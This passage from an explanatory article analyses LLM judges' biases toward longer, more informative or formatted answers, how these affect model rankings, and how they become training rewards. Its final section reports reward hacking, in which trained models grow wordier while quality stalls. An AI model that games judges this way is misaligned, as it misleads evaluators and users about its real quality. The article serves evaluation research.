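A preference for the longer written answer was common among the judges in these four studies, and it was largest when the difference in length was large. The preference for markdown was stronger than the preference for length in the one study that measured both, but that study covered only five judges. Neither preference was universal, and there is only weak evidence that any LLM judge prefers the shorter of two equally good answers. Claude's −0.12 could be chance, and the clear preferences for shorter translations came from systems trained for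 translation. The newest judge in the four studies is GPT-5, released in 2025, so the results may not apply to models released in 2026.

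## Why does length decide some verdicts and not others?

A judge's preference for length can be equally strong on every pair and still decide only the close ones. A large difference in quality outweighs it, but when the judge sees no difference in quality, length is one of the few things left that can decide the verdict. A Bradley-Terry model with a term for length predicts the size of the effect in each case.

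### A choice model with quality and length

The extended model gives the log-odds that a judge picks answer A. The odds are the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so 0 means an even chance:

log-odds of A = w_q × (quality of A − quality of B) + w_l × log₂(length of A / length of B)

Here w_q is the weight of one step in quality, such as one point on a five-point scale, and w_l is the weight of one doubling in length. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns log-odds of x into a probability.

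Suppose, with invented weights, that each step in quality adds 3 to an answer's log-odds of winning and each doubling of length adds 0.7. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, the longer one has log-odds of 0.7 and wins 67% of the time. If the shorter answer is one quality step better, the longer one has log-odds of −3 + 0.7 = −2.3 and wins only 9% of the time, compared with 5% if both were the same length.

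| Rival's lead in quality | Wins at equal length | Wins at twice the length | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Half a step | 18% | 31% | 13 points |
| One step | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Two steps | 0.2% | 0.5% | under 1 point |

Doubling the length doubles the odds in every row. The gain in percentage points shrinks as the probability p moves away from 50%, because a small change in log-odds changes p by about p × (1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. An answer would need about 3 / 0.7 = 4.3 doublings, or about 20 times the length, to have an even chance against a rival that is one step better.

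The formula uses the quality difference that the judge detects. If the judge cannot solve a question, it may detect almost no difference between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose it detects only a tenth of a step in favor of the right answer, and the wrong answer is twice as long. The log-odds for the wrong answer are then −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, so the judge picks it 60% of the time. The same weight for length can therefore cause errors both on real ties and on hard questions that have a right answer.

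Position bias seems to follow a similar pattern. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, swapping the order of two passages changed the judge's choice more often when people had graded the passages similarly.

### What a tie option changes

The formula so far forces the judge to pick a winner. In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a threshold t to the Bradley-Terry model, so that small differences can end in a tie. If d is the log-odds from the formula above and σ is the logistic function, then:

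P(A wins) = σ(d − t)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − t)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula with separate cutoffs for people and for each LLM judge. The formula can therefore describe a judge that ranks answers as people do but declares ties less readily.

The next table keeps the invented weights and sets t to 1.5. One answer is again twice as long as the other.

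| Pair | Verdicts allowed | Longer wins | Tie | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Winner only | 67% | – | 33% |
| Equal quality | Winner or tie | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| Shorter is one step better | Winner only | 9% | – | 91% |
| Shorter is one step better | Winner or tie | 2% | 29% | 69% |

When ties are allowed, the judge correctly rates 59 of 100 equal-quality pairs as ties. Forcing a choice turns those ties into 36 more wins for the longer answer and 23 more for the shorter one. It also hides from the operator that the judge rated the answers as about equal.

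The drawback of the threshold is that the judge now declares a tie on 29% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The better answer wins 69% of these pairs, but would win 82% if both answers were the same length. Length therefore lowers its win rate by 13 points, compared with 4 points under a forced choice, and most of the lost wins become ties.

A judge may lack a useful threshold for declaring ties even when the prompt allows them. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only about 9% of the Search Arena pairs that users had tied. If those pairs were exactly equal in quality and length, that rate would imply a threshold of about 0.2, close to a forced choice.

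Davidson proposed another version in 1970, which gives ties their own share and leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. With the same weights, the longer of two equally good answers wins 67% of the verdicts that name a winner. Under Rao and Kupper's version it wins 76%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the shorter answer's wins. So if two judges give length the same weight, the one that declares more ties could look more biased in its remaining verdicts.

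### Repeated text after the final answer

Remeli and Hardt ran an experiment that can test the choice model. Some models keep writing after their final answer, either repeating the last sentence or making up another question and answering it, which Remeli and Hardt call "echo". On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, an automatic check flagged echo in 65% of the answers. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Judges tended to prefer answers without echo, but those answers were also more often correct, so the correlation alone could not show what the judges were reacting to.

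To find out, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had echo and made two altered versions of each. One added the question and answer three more times to the end of answer A, and the other did the same to answer B. OpenAI's o3 then judged the original pairs and both altered versions.

Across 500 pairs, o3 picked A 65% of the time in the original version, 29% with echo on A and 81% with echo on B. The difference between the two altered versions was 52 points (95% interval 46 to 57). On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference was only 7 points, with an interval from a 21-point penalty for echo to a 6-point advantage.

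Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness rather than echo when one answer is objectively right. But a judge that penalised echo equally on every pair could produce almost the same result.

A 29% chance corresponds to log-odds of −0.90 and an 81% chance to +1.45. The gap is 2.35, or about 1.17 for each echo. Suppose the judge would otherwise pick the correct answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.94:

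echo on the correct answer: 2.94 − 1.17 = 1.77, so the judge picks it 85% of the time

echo on the wrong answer: 2.94 + 1.17 = 4.11, so the judge picks the correct answer 98% of the time

The predicted difference is 13 points, well inside the interval, but it depends on how accurate the judge is. If the judge is right 97.5% of the time, the prediction is 7 points, the same as the observed figure. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the prediction is 23 points, slightly outside the interval.

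The 108 pairs may be among the 500. If so, the difference on the other 392 must have been about 64 points, which implies a stronger penalty. The prediction for a judge with 95% accuracy then rises to about 18 points, which is still inside the interval.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether o3 ignored the echo when one answer was correct, or penalised it as usual but correctness outweighed the penalty. About four times as many pairs would halve the width of the interval, which should be enough to distinguish 13 points from zero. A constant penalty is also only an approximation, since echo on A lowered the log-odds by 1.5 while echo on B raised them by 0.8.

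The repeated text made an answer longer, but o3 penalised it heavily, which is the opposite of what a simple preference for more words would predict. Judges that favour longer answers must be responding at least partly to something that usually comes with length but that repetition doesn't add.

### Longer answers usually contain more

The amount of information in an answer may explain why length decides some verdicts and not others. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the quality a judge sees as the sum of "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which normally grows with length.

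The test used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's ordinary answers were the baseline, so an equally good set of answers would win 50% of the time. Detailed answers did better than the ordinary ones, and concise answers did worse. Ordinary answers copied out three times won less than 50% of the time, even though they contained the same information. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost.

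The result for copied answers agrees with Remeli and Hardt's finding, although the judge and the tasks were different. The comparison of detailed and concise answers is weaker evidence of a bias, because a detailed answer may be better. Hu and colleagues also measured information with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much a text adds given the instruction. In their data, this measure rose with word count, so the comparison cannot fully separate information from length.

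### Judges that reward information without checking it

More information makes an answer better only if it is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer gave a name supposedly inscribed on a bench in the picture, while the other correctly explained that the name was not visible. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image did not show the name.

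The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image and without considering correctness. They then defined informativeness bias as:

bias = accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer − accuracy when they prefer the less informative one

The researchers define length bias the same way as informativeness bias, with "longer" in place of "more informative". Informativeness bias was larger than length bias for every judge on both benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench. The researchers measured informativeness bias again after making the two answers equally long. The table shows this bias in percentage points before and after the change.

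| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Most of the bias remained at equal length, so length alone does not explain it. The table does not establish Zou and colleagues' stronger claim that informativeness bias is the root cause of length bias. To test that, they would have to make the answers equally informative and check whether the judges still prefer the longer one.

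The bias score may also partly reflect that some items are harder to judge than others. When people prefer the less informative answer, the more informative one often contains an error that can be found only by checking the image, and a judge could miss that error even if it had no bias toward detail.

These judges made little use of the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge only from 66.5% to 65.5%. In the choice model, a judge that does not check the image detects little difference in correctness, so detail decides the verdict. When judges had to correct both answers against the image before comparing them, the bias fell by up to 17%, which supports this explanation for part of the bias.

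All of this evidence comes from judges of answers about images. A judge of plain text can fail to check a calculation or a fact, much as these judges can overlook the image.

### How much weight judges give to length

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 50,013 pairs of answers to estimate how much weight each of 21 judges gives to 87 attributes, including correctness, completeness and verbosity. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, decided which answer had more of each attribute. The researchers then fitted the choice model, with 87 terms instead of two, to find the weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute verdicts.

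In one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one answer and 11 preferred the other, excluding two small judges that usually picked whichever answer came second. All 19 agreed that one answer was more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view agreed that the other was more insightful. The judges seem to have identified the same differences but weighted them differently.

The table shows the size of the average weight for five attributes, on a scale where 1 is the average of all 87, but not whether a judge rewards or penalises the attribute. The other columns cover pairs on which two judges picked different winners. They show how often both judges consistently saw a difference in the attribute and, when they did, how often they agreed on which answer had more of it.

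| Attribute | Size of weight | Both judges saw a difference | Agreed on its direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 3.94 | 9.9% | 66.0% |
| Completeness | 1.29 | 20.7% | 81.9% |
| Informativeness | 1.00 | 38.5% | 87.4% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 44.4% | 92.5% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 18.6% | 84.5% |

Correctness has about five times the weight of verbosity in the overall verdict. But when two judges disagreed on that verdict, they rarely both saw a clear difference in correctness. They saw a difference in verbosity more than four times as often. This fits the idea that length matters most when neither answer is clearly more correct, although some of the questions may have had no single final answer to check.

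The figure for verbosity captures only part of the effect of length, because longer answers also tend to be more complete and informative, and those attributes have their own weights. When attributes overlap this much, the fitting method can divide the weight between them somewhat arbitrarily. The weights describe how a judge behaves, not how it reaches a verdict internally.

Like measured length preferences, the weight for verbosity differed between judges. Its standard deviation was about 3.6 times what estimation error alone would produce, so a single weight for all LLM judges would hide real differences.

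### Do judges learn the preference from people?

Developers train models partly on preferences between answers, so a model could learn to favour length wherever the preferred answers tend to be longer. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose answer was the preferred one 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with preferences from AI models, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from benchmarks. A judge trained on data like Nectar would probably learn to reward length, and one trained on data like PPE Best-of-K would probably learn to penalise it. Researchers traced a length bias in the translation scorer MetricX to its training data, but the evidence for LLM judges is indirect.

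If judges simply copied people, they would give length the same weight as people do. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by splitting a judge's score for an answer into a human part and a deviation:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features of the answer

The human score estimates how much people like the answer, and β measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on that score. The features include length, creativity and bold text, and γ contains a weight for each. A weight of zero means the feature has no effect on the judge's verdicts beyond what the human score predicts.

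The weight for length was negative for all six judges, both on BigGen Bench, where people rate single answers, and on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano, which means the judges favored length less than the users did. The judges favored bold text more than the users did, with weights from 0.25 to 0.77.

A judge with a negative weight can still score longer answers higher, but by less than people do. For example, if a given increase in length raises the human score by 1, and β is 1, a weight of −0.54 leaves the judge's score 0.46 higher.

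In *PRIMEAPE*, by contrast, judges favoured the longer answer somewhat more often than the annotators did. The two studies compared judges with different people, and Chatbot Arena users may like long answers more than paid annotators do. The methods also differ. Maia Polo and colleagues separate the effect of length from the effects of bold text and creativity, whereas the *PRIMEAPE* figures count every choice of the longer answer, whatever the reason. If longer answers also have more bold text, some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for formatting.

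Maia Polo and colleagues did not vary length on its own either, so an unmeasured feature could explain part of their result. On technical questions, they found no statistically significant differences between judges and people, though the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

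## How much do these errors change benchmark rankings?

On benchmarks with known answers, ranking models by an LLM judge's pairwise verdicts usually gives an order close to ranking them by accuracy, even though the judge often has to choose between two equally correct answers. But the judge's errors can decide the order when models are close in quality, as they are at the top of public leaderboards.

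### Ranking models without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt compared the two kinds of ranking on free-form versions of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (difficult questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions), GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compared two answers at a time and had to pick the one it judged more likely to be correct. It had no reference answer and could not declare a tie. The researchers turned its verdicts into Bradley-Terry scores.

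They measured the difference between the two rankings as the share of model pairs in the wrong order. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if four of those pairs are the wrong way round, the share is 8.9%. A random ranking would get about 50% wrong. Many papers report Kendall's tau instead, which contains the same information when no models are tied:

τ = 1 − 2 × share of pairs in the wrong order

The researchers also tested direct judging, in which gpt-oss-20b marked each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without a reference. The last two columns of the table show the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order. The direct judging figures for every benchmark except SimpleQA are converted from the published tau values.

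| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparisons | Pairwise judging | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 6% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 7% | 5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 20% | 38% |

Rankings from pairwise judging had only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. About 58% of all comparisons were between two correct or two incorrect answers. When Remeli and Hardt built rankings from those comparisons alone, 16% of model pairs were in the wrong order on average, still far better than chance. Using only the comparisons with exactly one correct answer roughly halved the ranking errors on GSM8K (from 7.4% to 3.4%) and BIG-Bench Hard (from 7.7% to 3.8%).

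Direct judging did slightly better than pairwise judging on those four benchmarks and needed fewer calls to the judge. The main evidence for pairwise judging therefore comes from SimpleQA, where the judge could correctly answer very few of the questions.

### When the judge does not know the answers

gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on its own. Ranking models by its pairwise verdicts put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% for direct judging. Converting the value of tau in the paper's appendix gives 22% instead of 20%. Remeli and Hardt repeated the test with other judges. The shares of misordered pairs in this table were also converted from tau, except those for gpt-oss-20b.

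| Judge | Own accuracy on SimpleQA | Pairwise judging | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

Pairwise judging produced better rankings than direct judging with three of the four weak judges. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, which did better with direct judging even though it was far too lenient, accepting 91.3% of the attempted answers. It still ranked the models well because it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models, but only 1.2% to 2.2% of those from the three most accurate.

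Phi-4's direct verdicts nearly reversed the SimpleQA accuracy ranking. That ranking excludes questions a model declines to answer, but Phi-4 marked 76.7% of those non-answers as incorrect, which lowered the rank of models that decline to answer more often.

Remeli and Hardt conclude that pairwise judging is the safer choice when nobody knows how good the judge is. That is true in most of these cases, but with Phi-4 and Gemma as judges, the pairwise ranking was not much better than a random one. Someone without an answer key could not easily tell those two judges from gpt-oss-120b.

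### Why a ranking can survive biased verdicts

Suppose two models answer the same questions, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The first model's win rate is:

win rate = t × p + x × a + y × (1 − a)

Here x is the share of questions that only the first model gets right, y is the share that only the second gets right, and t is the share of ties, where both are right or both are wrong. When exactly one answer is correct, the judge picks it with probability a. The first model wins a share p of the ties.

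If the judge's errors are random, on average they shrink the better model's lead but do not reverse it. Suppose two models tie on 58% of the questions, the first alone is right on 26%, and the second alone is right on 16%. If ties are split evenly, the first model gets 55% of the wins from a perfect judge and 54% from a judge that is right 90% of the time. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the weaker model could easily come out ahead. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points, and the ranking is fairly reliable.

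Unlike random error, bias does not average out. It changes the order of two models only if it favours the less accurate one by enough to outweigh the difference in accuracy. If all models write equally long answers, a judge's preference for length cannot affect their ranking.

The models in this study often differed widely in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the three least accurate models answered 4% to 11% of their attempted questions correctly, and the three most accurate answered 45% to 54%. A modest bias would rarely reverse the order of two models that far apart.

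A bias can even make rankings more accurate if the preferred feature is more common in the answers of better models. For example, some weaker models produced the repeated text ("echo") that judges are biased against. In 46.7% of the BIG-Bench Hard comparisons between equally correct answers, exactly one answer had this fault. A judge that used it to break ties would tend to pick the more accurate model, although the fault had no bearing on correctness.

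Remeli and Hardt also added terms to the Bradley-Terry model for answer length, headings, bold text, lists, and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. The corrected rankings were at best slightly closer to the accuracy rankings. The judges may still have been biased, but on these benchmarks any bias seldom favoured the less accurate model strongly enough to raise its rank.

### Limits of the ranking study

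All five benchmarks have checkable answers, and Remeli and Hardt leave open whether the result holds for questions without them. They also did not test models trained to win pairwise comparisons. Such a model could learn to produce the features that judges favor without becoming more accurate, and those features would then no longer indicate accuracy.

Frontier models may also lack some of the flaws that helped the judges here. GPT-4o's answers, for instance, had no echo. On a leaderboard of strong models, a judge would probably have to break ties on something else, such as length or formatting.

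The researchers also removed models so that those remaining differed from each other by at least one percentage point in accuracy. This makes ranking easier, because models with similar accuracy are the hardest to order. To check the effect, they restored the removed models on GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41. Tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, meaning the share of misordered pairs rose from about 7% to 9%.

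This re-run supports the ranking as a whole more than it supports the order of models with similar accuracy. Each restored model was close in accuracy to some other model but far from most of the 40 others, so the average is a poor measure of how often the judge misordered two models less than a point apart. The average also gives a mistake at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as a mistake about first place.

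### Two equally accurate models

The same formula shows what can happen when neither model is more accurate. Suppose 58% of the questions are ties, and each model alone is right on 21%. One model writes answers about twice as long as the other's and wins 67% of the ties, close to the rate at which judges picked the longer answer in *PRIMEAPE*. On the other questions, the judge is right 90% of the time. The longer-winded model's win rate is:

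0.58 × 0.67 + 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.10 = 0.599

It wins about 60% of the comparisons, which puts it 69 Elo points ahead of a model that is just as accurate.

A judge with 100% accuracy instead of 90% would produce the same 69 points, because at 90% each model gains as many wins from the judge's errors as it loses to them. A high score on a test like JudgeBench therefore doesn't reduce this kind of error.

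The lead could also be larger, because this calculation assumes that length affects only ties. If doubling the length adds 0.7 to the log-odds on every question, as in the earlier choice model, the wordier model wins about 63% of the comparisons and leads by about 90 points. The lead also grows with the share of ties. Elsewhere in their paper, Remeli and Hardt estimate that exactly one answer is correct in 26% to 37% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, which would mean 63% to 74% ties instead of 58%. With those shares, and length again affecting only ties, the lead is 76 to 89 points.

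To draw level, the concise model would have to be much more accurate. The two models have equal win rates when:

(y − x) × (2a − 1) = t × (2p − 1)

With the original numbers, the right-hand side is 0.58 × 0.34 = 0.197 and 2a − 1 is 0.8, so the concise model needs an accuracy lead of 0.197 / 0.8, or about 25 percentage points. If one-sided ties like these were common and unrelated to accuracy, Remeli and Hardt would probably have found far more than 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. The example shows how a bias can affect a particular pair of models, not how it affects a typical pair.

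Adding more questions does not help, because it narrows the margin of error around 60% and makes the false lead look more certain. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about judges' biases in general, and reports that these biases are often about as large as the differences between models that benchmarks are meant to detect.

### How close the top models are

A 69-point lead would be very large at the top of a public leaderboard. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, published on 22 November, the first model led the second by 7 points, and the top 15 models were within 34 points of one another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 69 points below the leader.

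A 7-point lead means the first model should win about 51% of its comparisons with the second. In the example above, the more verbose model would get such a lead by winning 51.7% of the ties instead of 50%. Few studies of length bias are large enough to detect a preference this small.

Arena ranks models using more than 9 million human votes, so its ranking shows how narrow the gaps between models are but doesn't measure how often LLM judges get them wrong. However, Arena announced in July 2026 that it would add automated scores to use until enough people have voted. Errors in those scores could affect where a new model first appears in the ranking.

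*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a ranking depends on individual votes. The method estimates how much each vote changes the gap between two models' scores, removes the votes that do most to keep one model ahead, and recalculates the scores. In an older set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

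The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes, a user had preferred a model ranked 43rd or 45th to one of them. Such a result affects Bradley-Terry scores unusually strongly because the formula gives it a very low probability. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that some users may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

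Rankings from LLM judges were also fragile. In a set of 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons judged by an LLM, removing nine verdicts changed which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference in fragility between rankings from human judges and those from LLM judges.

MT-Bench's rankings were more robust, and changing first place required removing 40 of 2,400 LLM verdicts or 92 of 3,355 human votes. The researchers suggest this may be because of its expert annotators and carefully written questions. MT-Bench also compares only six models, and the order of two models is generally harder to change when their scores are further apart.

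These tests remove the votes that most affect the ranking. The result means that the two leading models were nearly tied, and that even a slight bias towards one could have decided which came first. It does not mean that the ranking was wrong, since removing two of the 57,477 votes at random would almost never change the order.

Leaderboards can show uncertainty about the order of close models by giving them the same rank. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a ranking in which models tie if their confidence intervals overlap. These intervals account for the uncertainty from a limited number of votes, but not for a bias shared by the voters or judges, which shifts the whole interval.

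### Open-ended benchmarks

Without an answer key, researchers can only compare a judge's ranking with one based on human preferences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons of nine models. They left out comparisons that users had called a tie. Five LLM judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie. A verdict that changed with the order also counted as a tie. The last column shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each judge ranked differently from the human votes.

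| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Model pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 of 36 |

Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the judges' rankings would mostly agree with the human ranking, with a median tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67. The two best judges matched the human ranking as closely as gpt-oss-20b matched the accuracy rankings, but GPT-6 Luna's ranking was only slightly closer to the human one than a random order would be. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may partly explain its poor result.

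The direction of each judge's bias helps explain the differences. People ranked Anthropic's three models last, so Luna changed the order by favouring them 24.5 percentage points more than people did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's models by 15.5 points more than people did, but people had already ranked those first and fourth, so this mostly widened existing gaps. Some of the widening may not be bias, because individual votes are noisy and a more consistent judge with the same preferences would also produce larger gaps.

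More verdicts did not make the poorly matched judges agree with people. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models where people clearly preferred one model to the other. Twenty-five verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the human order reliably for 22 of the pairs. Even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts per pair), Luna failed to do so for 16 pairs, Opus for eight and Sonnet for six.

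A judge can differ from the human ranking without being wrong. Han and Kim suggest that the larger Claude models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than Arena's users do, but they did not test this. People's votes depend partly on style. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and markdown in *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the order of the models changed. Remeli and Hardt could use an answer key to check whether a similar adjustment brought the ranking closer to the truth. Nobody has an equivalent check for open-ended questions, so it is unknown how much of a model's lead comes from better answers and how much from a style that voters or judges like.

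## What happens when a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards?

Models trained on a judge's rewards often learn to write longer answers, and in some experiments their scores rise while other measures of quality fall. Training is a harder test of a judge than benchmarking because the model changes its answers in response to the verdicts. A slight preference for the longer of two equally good answers causes errors on a benchmark's fixed set of texts, but in training it makes longer answers more likely at every step, and each step builds on the last.

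Small changes at each training step compound quickly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model's answers became four times as long over 300 steps. Steady growth of only 0.46% per step would produce that increase.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

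As in a ranking, the noise in a judge's verdicts largely averages out during training, but the bias does not. "Reward hacking" here means training that increases the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays the same or falls.

### How a small preference becomes a strong signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training method in which the model writes several answers to each question. The method compares their rewards and makes the better answers more likely. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

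advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers, and the judge scores them 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 in order of length. The average is 7.15 and the standard deviation is 0.112. The table compares this group with one whose answers differ in quality.

| Answer | Score when quality is equal | Score when quality differs | Advantage in both groups |
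|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 7.0 | 4 | −1.34 |
| Second shortest | 7.1 | 5 | −0.45 |
| Second longest | 7.2 | 6 | +0.45 |
| Longest | 7.3 | 7 | +1.34 |

The scores span 0.3 points in one group and 3 points in the other, but the advantages are identical because the division removes the scale. Training therefore encourages the longest of four equally good answers as strongly as it would an answer three points better than the worst.

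Over many questions, the effect of these rewards on answer length depends on how often answers are tied. When answers differ in quality and quality is unrelated to length, the best answer is sometimes long and sometimes short, so the effects on length roughly cancel. But a judge with a length bias usually favours the longer of equally good answers, so in ties the effects add up.

With two answers per question, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their scores preserves only which answer scored higher, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). Scores of 7.0 and 7.1 then have the same effect as scores of 2 and 9.

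The division also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the minimum error in the training update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Updates are therefore least reliable for questions on which all the answers score about the same.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. Higher rewards do not necessarily mean better answers, though. On a set of opinion questions in *When Rewards Depend on the Group*, the division made no clear difference with two answers per group and made results slightly worse with four.

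*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes training a model to recommend items, using the share of people who had named an item as the reward. An item named by one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as one named by all 40, though the paper describes this as a worst case, not a typical outcome. One training run with this reward became unstable, but another, with a different model and a control on length, worked well.

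Without the division, the advantages in the example above would be −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15 for the equally good answers, and would range from −1.5 to +1.5 for the others. The equally good answers would have a tenth of the others' influence, but they would still push the model towards longer answers.

Exact ties are safer. If the judge gave all four answers a 7, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect on training. Coarse scores produce more ties, so they can protect against small biases, even though they make a judge poor at choosing the best of several answers. But they also hide real differences, so the model learns less.

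### When tied pairs need a winner

Reward models learn from pairs in which one answer carries the label "chosen" and the other "rejected", and the labels can come from a judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labelled. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, written as an error for training to reduce:

loss = log(1 + e^(reward of rejected answer − reward of chosen answer))

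When the two answers' rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 point higher, and to 0.05 if it is 3 points higher. The loss always falls as this gap widens, so the formula treats a forced choice between two equal answers the same as a clear win.

The damage depends on how the labeller breaks ties. If it chooses at random, the longer of two equally good answers wins half the time, so the best-fitting reward gap between longer and shorter answers over many such pairs is zero. The labels add noise but no preference for length.

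Suppose instead that the longer answer wins 68.7% of the tied pairs, the rate at which judges picked it in *PRIMEAPE*. If the reward model can distinguish the answers only by length, the best fit scores the longer one higher by log(0.687 / 0.313) = 0.79. An answer that wins 95% of the time would get a lead of 2.94, so the reward model would prefer longer answers about a quarter as strongly as it prefers clearly better ones.

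GRPO would then magnify that preference in any group of equally good answers. Random labelling at one stage and a small bias at another can both be harmless on average, but a consistent bias passes from the labels to the reward model and then to the trained model.

This calculation shows what the formula does with such labels, but not how much of the length preference in real reward models comes from tied pairs. Longer answers may also win many pairs because they are better, and those wins would contribute to the preference too.

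### RewardBench 2's test with several right answers

The 102 Ties questions in RewardBench 2 test how reward models treat equally good answers. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. Malik and colleagues wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand.

The score combines two tests. The first checks whether every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and the second checks whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The second test matters because a reward model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still give one right answer a much higher reward than the others.

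The table shows two invented sets of rewards, with the advantages that GRPO would calculate from them.

| Answer | Small spread: reward | Small spread: advantage | Large spread: reward | Large spread: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | +0.70 | 5.0 | +1.73 |
| Green | 4.9 | +0.58 | 3.2 | −0.45 |
| Blue | 4.8 | +0.45 | 3.1 | −0.58 |
| Brown (wrong) | 3.0 | −1.73 | 3.0 | −0.70 |

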